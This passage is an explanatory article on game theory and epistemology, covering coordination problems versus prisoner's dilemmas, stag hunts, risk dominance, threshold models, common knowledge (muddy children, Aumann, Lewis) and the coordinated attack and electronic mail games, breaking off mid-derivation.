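# Coordination problems and the cost of creating common knowledge

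## What is a coordination problem, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

A coordination problem has more than one stable outcome, at least one of them better for everyone, and each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. A group can stay in the worse outcome even though every member would prefer the better one, because nobody wants to move alone. Bank runs, currency attacks and the choice of technologies that need a minimum number of users are examples, as Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim note in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020). The same reasoning may apply to AI developers who say they would welcome a slower pace yet keep racing. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, a coordination problem is distinct from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In both, a group ends up with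 less than it could have had, but for different reasons.

In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) gives an everyday example of a coordination problem. Two co-workers are riding home on a packed bus, one near the front door and the other near the back. Before their usual stop, a mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both of them to come and have a drink. Each would enjoy the drink but cares mainly about the other's company. The doors open, and each must decide separately whether to get off.

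If the rider at the back cannot see whether her friend heard the shout, she stays on, and he may too, even if both heard it. If she sees him look up and search the crowd for her but cannot tell whether he found her, she knows that he heard, but not whether he knows that she heard. He might stay on because he is unsure, so she still has reason to stay. If their eyes meet at the moment of the shout, all these doubts disappear and they get off. The invitation has become common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

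Chwe shows where the difficulty comes from by making the person on the pavement the boyfriend of one of the riders, who would rather join him than stay with the co-worker. That rider will get off whatever the co-worker does. The co-worker then needs to know only that the other rider heard the shout, and any further knowledge about what each knows of the other's knowledge no longer matters. In a coordination problem, each person's choice must depend on the other's.

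### Payoff tables and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists set out such situations in a payoff table. Each row stands for a choice by one player and each column for a choice by the other. Each cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff and then the column player's. The higher a player's payoff, the more that player likes the outcome. Payoffs need not be money and can include concern for other people.

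A best reply is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best reply to the others. On the bus, each rider's best reply is to do what the other does, so both getting off and both staying on are equilibria, although both riders prefer getting off together.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on firearms charges. Silence is the cooperative choice here, and confession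 is defection. The philosopher Brian Skyrms puts numbers on the game in an address to the American Philosophical Association, *The Stag Hunt* (2001):

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same holds for the column player, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 2. Both would prefer the 3 they could get from mutual cooperation, but that outcome is not stable, because either player gains by switching to defection.

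This argument doesn't depend on what either prisoner believes the other will do, so each needs to know only their own payoffs. Even a prisoner who is certain that the accomplice will stay silent can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by confessing.

Skyrms compares this game with the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a deer if both stay at their posts. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, regardless of what the other does. A hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing.

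| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunts stag, a hunter gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. If the other hunts hare, he gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so the game has two Nash equilibria in which each makes a definite choice, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. If their choices differ, either hunter would do better by switching to match the other. Neither is tempted to desert a partner who is sure to keep hunting stag. David Hume had described the same structure in the eighteenth century with two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

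### Why the better outcome can be the riskier one

A hunter's best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other will hunt stag. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. Hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4.

The threshold is high because the possible gain is small next to the possible loss. A hunter who switches from hare to stag gains 1 if the partner comes along and loses 3 if not, so the odds of company have to be better than three to one. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure of the partner will therefore go after hares. If the partner reasons in the same way from the same doubt, both end up with 3 when they could have had 4, and neither has made a mistake. (At exactly 3/4 both choices pay the same. There is a further equilibrium in which each hunter picks stag at random three times in four,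 but a slight shift in either one's expectations tips the pair towards one of the definite outcomes.)

A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. Stag then yields 2 on average, while hare still yields 3. This makes hare risk-dominant, a concept from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium action is the one that is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. The stag equilibrium is still better for both players, and Skyrms describes the rational hunter as drawn toward stag by mutual benefit and toward hare by personal risk.

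The better equilibrium can also be the risk-dominant one. If a hare were worth only 1, the threshold would fall to 1/4 and stag would be risk-dominant. The payoff to a deserted stag hunter also matters. If it were 2.5 and the other original payoffs stayed the same, stag would be the better choice whenever 4*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* > 1/3. Both equilibria would remain and the reward for success would be no larger, but an undecided hunter would now choose stag.

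Risk dominance describes what a player should do in a particular state of doubt, but actual players are not always in that state. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments and ran a new one, and found that people chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant. But some groups settled on stag when hare was risk-dominant, and in some games most people avoided stag even though it was risk-dominant.

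### Many players, and how a group gets stuck

This doubt grows with the number of players. Hume remarked that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand people could hardly do so. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many hunters. Suppose the payoffs are still 4, 0 and 3, the hunt fails if even one person leaves, and each member treats the others' choices as independent. In a group of ten, someone who thinks each of the other nine is 90 per cent reliable should expect all nine to stay only about 39 per cent of the time, and so should hunt hare. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if each of the nine is at least about 97 per cent reliable. In a group of a thousand, each of the others would have to be more than 99.9 per cent reliable.

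In most real cases, the joint action needs many participants but not all of them. A protest is safer and more likely to succeed above a certain size. A technical standard becomes useful once enough people adopt it. Chwe's example is the 1984 Macintosh, which was incompatible with existing personal computers, so its owners could easily exchange data only with one another. Few people would write software for it if few bought it, so each buyer had reason to wait for others to buy one.

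Suppose each of a hundred people would switch to a new standard if they expected at least sixty others to switch. Everyone switching is an equilibrium, and so is nobody switching. If nobody has switched yet, a person who switches alone loses compatibility with the others and doesn't lead anyone else to switch. Even if fifty people switch together, each has too few companions and does better by switching back. The old standard survives even though all hundred would be happier if everyone used the new one.

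People usually differ in what number or share of others they must see acting before they join in, and the exact pattern of these differences can decide the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter calls this number or share a person's threshold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines a hundred people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another after seeing one person riot, another after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and the riot grows to include all hundred. But if someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, nobody joins the first person, and the riot has one participant instead of a hundred.

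Granovetter concludes that one cannot safely infer people's preferences from what their group does, and this applies to peaceful action too. A workforce that never strikes may be content, or it may be full of people who would strike if a few more colleagues went first. In this model, people act one after another and can see who has already acted. If they have to commit at the same time, each must also guess the others' thresholds.

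Trial and error does not reliably free a group that is stuck. Skyrms considers a large population whose members meet at random and gradually adopt whichever choice has had the highest payoff. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare has the higher payoff, so the population returns to hunting hare after any small disturbance. Occasional random experiments can eventually move the population to stag hunting, but they can move it back more easily. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, more than three-quarters of a hare-hunting population must try stag by chance before stag becomes the better choice, while a stag-hunting population switches to hare if only a little over a quarter try it. When such experiments are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare.

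*How large looms the ghost of the past?* describes an experiment on how strongly a bad history holds people back in variants of the stag hunt. The experiment assigned groups their precedents at random, whereas earlier studies had relied on whatever precedents arose during play. A history of the worse equilibrium did make the better one harder to reach, but by less than the earlier studies had suggested. Part of the difference arose because groups with different attitudes to risk tend to create different histories.

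### Why the remedies differ

In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player is tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' contributions without contributing. Suppose ten people have $10 each, and an organiser triples whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each $10 contributed becomes $30, of which the contributor gets back $3, so a contributor loses $7 however many others contribute. Each person ends with $30 if everyone contributes and $10 if no one does, but each is always better off individually keeping their own money. Telling the ten people what the others intend to do does not change the $7 loss from contributing.

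The remedy for a prisoner's dilemma has to change what people stand to gain or lose. Chwe lists legal penalties, social sanctions and repeated dealings in which people who free ride now lose cooperation later. A coordination problem does not require this, because each person already wants to take part if the others do. The two riders on the bus would get off without a fine or prize if each were sure the other would too, and eye contact gives them that assurance without effort or expense. Changing the payoffs can also help, as the deserted hunter with a payoff of 2.5 shows, but information alone may be enough.

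The two are easy to confuse. Someone who mistakes a coordination problem for a prisoner's dilemma may build an elaborate system of penalties when a credible public announcement would have been enough. Someone who makes the opposite mistake issues announcements that everyone hears, and perhaps sincerely approves of, without changing their behavior.

Repeated play can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Skyrms supposes that after each round of a prisoner's dilemma there is a 60 per cent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Players choose between "Trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, and "Always Defect", which never cooperates. Two Trigger players earn 3 each per round, or 7.5 each in total. A defector who meets a Trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the 1.5 further rounds expected,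 for a total of 7. The Trigger player in that match gets 1 in the first round and 3 over the remaining rounds, for a total of 4. Two defectors get 5 each.

| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Other plays Trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Always Defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice of Trigger or Always Defect. The prospect of future dealings removes the temptation to cheat a cooperator, but neither player knows what the other will do. Trigger is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to play it, so Always Defect is still risk-dominant. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the chance of another round exceeds one-half, and Trigger becomes risk-dominant once that chance exceeds two-thirds.

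Sanctions raise a similar difficulty. Chwe observes that people usually want to help punish free riders only if others will join them. A group that uses penalties to escape a prisoner's dilemma may therefore first have to solve a coordination problem about enforcement.

### Mixed cases and disagreement over the goal

Some situations combine the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 25 supporters of a proposal who need 13 votes to carry it, where voting is a small nuisance and winning is worth far more. If nobody else votes, a single vote is wasted, so everyone abstaining is an equilibrium. Exactly 13 people voting is another, because each of their votes is decisive. All 25 prefer this outcome to losing, so the group has a coordination problem. But the 12 who stay at home do better than those who vote, so each supporter would like to be among them. Chwe uses the term more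 strictly and would exclude this case, because he requires that a person's motivation to take part never falls as more people join. People's motivations can still differ under this condition. A protest can include militants who will march with a few companions, moderates who need a large turnout to make it seem reasonable, and hangers-on who like being in a big crowd.

Protests may not meet the condition. *Protests as strategic games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment with university students during Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement. The researchers asked students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, they gave a randomly chosen group truthful information about other people's plans. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely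 to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely. That looks more like free riding than a stag hunt. The evidence comes from students in one movement, and people who fear arrest if the crowd is too small may behave differently, but it means that a protest should not count as a coordination problem merely because many people have to act together.

In other cases, people agree that they should coordinate but have trouble settling on how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, there are four equilibria, one for each floor where they might meet. Neither spouse minds which floor it is, so no outcome is riskier or better than another. They only need some reason to expect each other on the same floor.

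Coordination is harder when the members care which option they settle on. Chwe cites the political scientist David Laitin on Ghana, where many people would like a common indigenous national language but disagree about which it should be. Suppose two firms can each adopt standard A or standard B and earn nothing unless they match. The first firm earns 3 if they match on A and 2 if they match on B, while the second earns 2 on A and 3 on B. Both matches are equilibria, and each firm would rather match on its less favoured standard than not match at all. Better information about the payoffs would not settle which firm should give way. Each has a reason to hold out while it thinks the other might yield, but if both hold out, they earn nothing.

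## What is common knowledge, and what does it add to everyone knowing?

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which each student has learned that the instructor will be late but may think that no one else knows. If one student then mentions it in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge.

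There are many degrees between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge of depth 1, or simply mutual knowledge, if everyone knows it. It is mutual knowledge of depth 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it and, in general, of depth *n* if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge of depth *n* − 1. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every depth. A higher-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes, including what they believe about others' beliefs.

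People often say aloud what their listeners already know so that each person knows more about what the others know. Suppose a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white evening gown, she glares at him, and he says that it was his fault. He already knew that, and her glare shows that she did too, but until he speaks, she may not know that he knows.

### The muddy children puzzle

A puzzle about children with muddy foreheads shows how much the extra depth can matter. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version in 1953 and noted that it was already familiar.

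Suppose Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten spareribs together. Each can see the other two faces but not their own, and they do not talk or signal. The cook announces to all three that at least one of them has sauce on their face. The cook then rings a bell repeatedly, and at each ring any diner who has worked out that their own face is messy wipes it.

If only Cathy is messy, she sees two clean faces. The announcement must be about her, so she reaches for a napkin at the first ring.

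If Cathy and Jennifer are both messy, neither knows at the first ring that she is messy, because each sees one messy face, which could account for the announcement. But Cathy can reason that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces and wiped hers at the first ring. Jennifer did not, so Cathy must be messy. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

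If all three are messy, each sees two messy faces. Cathy knows that if she were clean, Jennifer and Mark would be in the two-person case and would wipe their faces at the second ring. When they do not, she concludes that she is messy. The other two reason the same way, so all three wipe their faces at the third ring. The argument extends to any number, so *k* messy diners all wipe their faces at the *k*th ring.

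With two or three messy faces, every diner could already see that somebody was messy, but without the announcement nobody would move, however many times the cook rang. Three messy diners would each reason from what two would do, and two from what one would do, and a lone messy diner would act only because of the announcement. *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015) gives a version in which a hundred children all have muddy foreheads and each can see the other ninety-nine. The teacher repeatedly asks anyone who knows that their own forehead is muddy to stand up, and nobody does. After the teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, the children stay seated for the next ninety-nine requests and all stand up at the hundredth.

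The cook's announcement adds the levels of mutual knowledge that the diners lack. When all three diners are messy, Cathy sees that Jennifer and Mark can each see a messy face, so everyone knows that everyone knows that somebody is messy. But Cathy cannot rule out that she is clean. If she were, Jennifer would see only Mark's messy face and could not rule out that she was clean herself. And if Cathy and Jennifer were both clean, Mark would see no messy face. So Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows that somebody is messy. Before the cook speaks, the fact is mutual knowledge of depth 2 but not of depth 3. For the hundred children it is mutual knowledge of depth 99, which is still not enough for them to begin working out who is messy.

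Inaction also creates common knowledge, because everyone witnesses it. When nobody picks up a napkin after the first ring, it becomes common knowledge that at least two faces are messy, since a lone messy diner would have picked one up. A second ring with no response raises the number to three. This works only if it is also common knowledge that the diners reason well. If Cathy thought Jennifer might be slow or distracted, she could infer nothing from Jennifer's failure to pick up a napkin.

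The cook also has to speak to the whole table. If the cook secretly whispered the same sentence to each of three messy diners, none of them would learn anything new about the faces or about what the others knew, and nobody would ever reach for a napkin.

### Aumann's account: what each person can rule out

No one can check an endless list of statements one at a time. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann replaced the list with a procedure. It starts with all the states the world might be in and divides them into cells for each person. A person can tell which cell contains the true state, but cannot distinguish between states in the same cell. This division is called the person's information partition.

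With only Cathy and Jennifer at the table there are four states. Before any announcement, each knows only the other's face:

| True state | States Cathy cannot rule out | States Jennifer cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **Both clean** | Both clean; only Cathy messy | Both clean; only Jennifer messy |
| **Only Cathy messy** | Both clean; only Cathy messy | Only Cathy messy; both messy |
| **Only Jennifer messy** | Only Jennifer messy; both messy | Both clean; only Jennifer messy |
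| **Both messy** | Only Jennifer messy; both messy | Only Cathy messy; both messy |

A fact is common knowledge between two people if it holds in the true state and in every state that can be reached from it in any number of steps. Each step goes from one state to another that at least one of the two people could not rule out if the first state were the true one. Aaronson calls this zigzagging between the partitions.

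Suppose Cathy and Jennifer are both messy, and each can see the other but not herself. Cathy cannot rule out that only Jennifer is messy. If that were so, Jennifer could not rule out that both are clean. So although both women know that somebody is messy, Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows it, and it is therefore not common knowledge.

The cook's announcement lets both women distinguish "both clean" from the other states. Starting from "both messy", the zigzag now reaches only "only Jennifer messy" and "only Cathy messy". Somebody is messy in each of these three states, so it is now common knowledge that somebody is messy. If neither woman acts at the first ring, the two states with one messy diner are also ruled out, because that diner would have acted, and only "both messy" remains. With three diners there are eight states, and before an announcement the zigzag connects them all.

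This account also defines a public event exactly, as one that cannot happen without everyone knowing it has happened. Because everyone knows of such an event whenever it happens, everyone also knows that everyone knows of it, and so on for every further level. Anything that is common knowledge follows from some public event.

Aumann's method is good for calculation, and he used it to prove that people who begin with the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Aaronson illustrates this with a person who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the person's sex and Bob learns the person's age. If the person is an old woman, Alice is certain that the person is a woman, while Bob puts the chance at one-half. Their estimates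 can differ because Bob does not know Alice's, and he adopts hers once she announces it.

The procedure assumes that people know one another's partitions, and it doesn't explain how they come to know what they know. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, point out that Aumann's model describes a consistent state of knowledge but not the steps of reasoning by which anyone could reach it. They return to an older account for those steps.

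### From Hume to Lewis

In 1740 David Hume argued that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. In 1960 Thomas Schelling described a couple who have lost each other in a department store, where each has to guess where the other expects them to go. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. That same year, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention*. Lewis described his theory as following Hume's lines and named Schelling's coordination games as its source, according to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. Cubitt and Sugden note in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) that the concept entered mainstream game theory only when others formulated it later, independently of Lewis.

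Lewis begins with a state of affairs in the world. Let *A* be the fact that the cook makes the announcement in front of all the diners. *A* makes it common knowledge that somebody is messy if three conditions hold:

1. Everyone at the table has reason to believe that *A* holds.
2. *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds.
3. *A* indicates to everyone that somebody is messy.

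Here, *A* "indicates" something to Cathy if having reason to believe *A* would thereby give her reason to believe that thing. Lewis adds that the diners must have reason to think they share background information and standards for drawing conclusions.

Cathy has reason to believe that the cook made the announcement, and therefore that somebody is messy. By the second condition, she also has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe that the cook made it. Since Jennifer draws conclusions as Cathy does, Cathy has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe that somebody is messy. The announcement indicates this conclusion to Cathy, so it indicates the same to Mark. Cathy therefore has reason to believe that Mark has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe that somebody is messy. This step can be repeated forever, adding a level each time.

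Vromen (2023) points out in *Reasoning with reasons* that Lewis never shows that the step from Cathy's conclusions to Jennifer's follows from his definition of indication, so the proof needs that step as a separate assumption. Cubitt and Sugden derive it from two more basic assumptions about how people reason. Vromen objects that their version does not allow a person to have reasons for two contradictory beliefs, which seems possible. In an example Vromen borrows, people had reason to think Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and reason to think he wasn't because he was a Republican.

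These conditions don't require anyone to hold infinitely many thoughts, because reasons to believe are not mental states. Cathy can have a reason to believe something that she never considers. The account therefore describes something weaker than knowledge, and Lewis later called his term "unfortunate", since what people have reason to believe may be false. People also may not act on what they have reason to believe, because they act on the beliefs they actually form.

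The weakness can be an advantage. Bozdag and Roy's *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) applies Lewis's account to a case devised by the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Two game-show contestants, in full view of each other, see a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then another with a 300 cm mast. If both press a button, each wins $1,000, but someone who presses alone loses $100. Because the second mast is clearly taller, it is obvious to both that they should press.

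But neither can judge heights exactly. Suppose the second mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, who cannot rule out that it looks 290 cm tall to the other. A contestant who saw 290 cm could not rule out that the other saw 280 cm, and after twenty such steps the height has fallen to 100 cm. So it is not common knowledge, in the strict sense of the endless hierarchy, that the second mast is taller than the first. Lederman argues from such cases that people practically never have common knowledge in this sense. Bozdag and Roy reply that a person can have good reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. Lewis's conditions can therefore hold when the hierarchy fails, which fits the ordinary judgement that both contestants can plainly see which mast is taller.

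### How a finite mind can hold it

In *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) argues that people do not hold the endless hierarchy in their heads, because the number of statements grows too fast even at the lower levels. Two people need 2 statements at the first level, 4 at the second and 8 at the third. Three people need 81 at the fourth level alone.

Lederman (2017), in a survey also called *Common Knowledge*, thinks that the infinite length is no great obstacle in itself, because one simple belief can take the place of infinitely many. For example, a person who believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus thereby believes, for every number above zero, that nobody has seen him exactly that many times. We still need to explain which simple belief plays this role in common knowledge.

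One possible finite representation of common knowledge is a belief that refers to itself. Clark imagines examining a conch shell on a beach with his son. Each is aware of the shell and of the whole scene, including the other's awareness of it. They both know that the shell is there, and they both know this whole statement. The statement is finite because it refers to itself, and people can derive further levels of knowledge from it as they need them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a definition of this kind in 1977, and Jon Barwise later gave it a precise mathematical form. Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, Barwise's definition is equivalent to the endless hierarchy.

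Clark still regards Lewis's public basis as more fundamental. Suppose Clark and his son each believe that they both believe Clark will be home at six. Clark believes this because he left his son a note, which his son never read, and his son believes it because he left Clark a note, which Clark never got. Their beliefs match, but neither is justified, because there is no single event that both of them witnessed.

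Experiments by De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people do infer deeply nested knowledge from public events. Participants rated how confident they were that characters in stories held various beliefs. In one story, two neighbours see a car crash in each other's presence. Average confidence was 88 per cent for knowledge of the event itself and still 73 per cent for beliefs with six levels of nesting. Asked whether beliefs nested to any depth would be justified, participants said yes 63 per cent of the time for public events, and 23 per cent of the time when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. People evidently use publicity as a shortcut for inferring such beliefs, though they sometimes apply it where it is not warranted.

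### What makes an event public

Everyone can notice an event without the event being public. De Freitas and colleagues describe residents of an apartment building who each peer through a crack in the drapes and see someone vandalising the courtyard. All of them know what happened, but none can see the others watching. Lederman quotes a similar contrast from the philosopher Jane Heal. Two people dining together hear a loud quarrel at the next table and exchange a grimace, and the quarrel is in the open between them. If one of them drops a piece of potato and the other politely pretends not to notice, both know about the potato, but it is not in the open.

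The simplest way to make an event public is for everyone to be there together. If a goat walks into a room or all the lights go out, everyone there can tell at once that everyone else has noticed. Two people can also tell this by making eye contact, as the riders on the bus did. In larger groups, Chwe argues, sitting in an inward-facing circle lets each person check that the others are paying attention. He finds this arrangement in the kivas, or ritual chambers, of the prehistoric American Southwest, in the council chambers of some American city halls and in festivals of the French Revolution.

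Chwe explains other features of ritual in the same way. In a group dance, anyone who stopped paying attention would disturb the pattern, so everyone can see that everyone else is following. Repetition makes each listener more likely to get the message, and a listener who notices the repetition knows that the others are more likely to have got it too. Television viewers cannot see each other, but people watching a very popular programme know that many others are watching too.

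A public event makes a fact common knowledge only if people can expect one another to draw the same conclusion from it. When Clark and his son look at the conch shell together, they have excellent evidence that they both know there is a shell, but poor evidence that they both know it is six years old. Chwe adds that people need shared symbols to know how others will understand a message. If half the people in a hall don't speak the speaker's language, an announcement won't make its content common knowledge among them.

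Private messages lack this mutual visibility even when every copy has the same text. Lederman discusses an example by the philosopher Daniel Greco in which a professor offers students $10 each if, without communicating, they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If the professor first tells the class that she grew up in Maine, "Maine" is the natural answer. If she instead whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know it, but none has reason to expect the others to write it. She could add a level of knowledge by whispering that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows she has. With more elaborate whispers, she could produce mutual knowledge of any chosen depth and still not make the fact public.

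Lederman notes that one can resist this argument. People quickly lose track of such statements, and in two studies they did little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. The whispers may seem inadequate only because nobody could follow them, or because the situation is so strange.

Suppose a hundred people each receive a private letter stating that the other ninety-nine are getting the same text. A reader who trusts the sender has some reason to think that the others know what it says. But she cannot see whether they opened, understood or believed their letters, and they cannot see whether she did. If each letter has a one-in-twenty chance of going unread, she should expect about five of the others to have missed it, but she won't know which ones. If someone instead reads the text aloud to all hundred in one room, each of them can see the others listening.

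## Why can an exchange of private messages fail to secure joint action?

People who cannot meet can still write to each other, and each reply confirms that an earlier message arrived. But if any message can get lost, no number of replies can replace a public event for two people who each refuse to act without being certain that the other will.

### The coordinated attack

The standard illustration is a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on opposite sides of a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if both attack at the same time, but the enemy will defeat either one alone. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost in the dark or be captured. In *Knowledge and Common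 Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) ask how long the generals will need to coordinate if the messenger happens to get through every time that night.

Two generals who can communicate only through a messenger who might not get through can never agree on a joint attack if neither will attack without being sure of the other. Suppose the northern general proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger delivers the proposal. The northern general does not know that it arrived and won't attack without knowing, so the southern general sends back a confirmation. Even if it arrives, the southern general does not know that it did, and knows that the northern general won't attack without it. The southern general therefore needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and the northern general, who sends it, will have the same doubt. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge.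 After three, the southern general knows that the northern general knows that the southern general knows of the proposal, but they still cannot attack.

A cleverer messaging scheme would not help. Suppose a scheme guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and take the case in which they attack after the fewest deliveries. The general who sent the last message to arrive doesn't know that it arrived, so he would have attacked even if it had been lost. Since the scheme never lets one general attack alone, the other would have attacked too. They would then have attacked after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The contradiction doesn't arise if the fewest deliveries is zero, but then the southern general has heard nothing and has no plan to attack. The argument holds however reliable the messenger is, as long as failure is possible.

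### Why the attack must be common knowledge

Computer scientists already knew that the problem had no solution. Halpern and Moses explained why by proving that if a scheme rules out a lone attack, any attack under that scheme is common knowledge when it happens.

Their proof assumes that each general follows fixed rules, so his actions depend only on what he has seen and the time on his clock. Suppose both are attacking. The northern general would also attack in every situation he cannot tell apart from the actual one. Because the scheme rules out a lone attack, the southern general would attack in all those situations too. Both are therefore attacking in every situation the northern general considers possible, which means he knows that they are. The same holds for the southern general. Since a joint attack cannot happen without both generals knowing of it, it is a public event in the exact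 sense and therefore common knowledge.

Messages cannot supply that common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any deliveries. The reason is a zigzag like the one that connected the states of the messy diners. The sender of the last message to arrive cannot distinguish the actual night from one on which that message got lost. On that other night, an earlier message was the last to arrive, and its sender cannot distinguish that night from one on which the earlier message was lost too. Repeating this step leads to a night without any deliveries, on which nobody attacks. An attack is therefore never common knowledge, so the generals never attack.

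Facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. If both generals can see the same clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If they had agreed before parting that they would attack at dawn, they would not have needed the messenger.

The messy diners needed only a limited depth of mutual knowledge. The generals can reach any finite depth if enough messages get through, but no finite depth is sufficient for a joint attack.

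Halpern and Moses acknowledge that real generals could probably make do with less than a guarantee. Dropping only the requirement that they attack simultaneously would not help, because no scheme can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. The generals can coordinate, however, if they accept a small risk that one will attack alone. Suppose the northern general sends six messengers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, and then attacks at dawn regardless. The southern general attacks if at least one messenger arrives. The northern general will then attack alone only one time in a million.

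The original problem includes neither payoffs nor probabilities. Halpern (2018) defends this choice in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*. The generals are on the same team, and their only opponent is the environment, which determines which messages arrive. The chance of failure is also hard to estimate in real computer networks, where messages often fail because of congestion. But people considering a risky joint action usually have their own interests and at least a rough idea of the odds.

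### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein added both payoffs and probabilities. In the game described by Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, two players choose between actions A and B, and the better joint action depends on which of two states they are in. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, call the players Lizzi and Joanna and give state a a probability of 0.51 and state b a probability of 0.49. The payoffs are:

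| Choices | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Both choose B** | 0 each | 2 each |
| **One chooses A, the other B** | 0 for A, −4 for B | 0 for A, −4 for B |

In state b, the game is a stag hunt. A is safe because it always yields 0, while B yields 2 if the other player also chooses it and −4 if not. B is therefore worth choosing only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it.

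Only Lizzi learns the state. In state a, her computer sends nothing. In state b, it automatically sends a message to Joanna's computer, which automatically confirms it. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same small probability *e* of getting lost, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each player's screen then shows how many messages her computer has sent, and they choose without further contact.

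If no message were ever lost, and each took half as long as the one before, the endless exchange would finish in a finite time and the state would be common knowledge. Choosing A in state a and B in state b would then be an equilibrium with a payoff of 2 for each player. If *e* is 0.01, an average of 99 messages arrive in state b before one fails. The players then usually know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, but they still never choose B.

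The reason lies in what a player can infer when the exchange stops. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent *t* messages and received no confirmation of the last one. Either that message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and Joanna's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. Given that one of these happened, the probability that Lizzi's own message got lost is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

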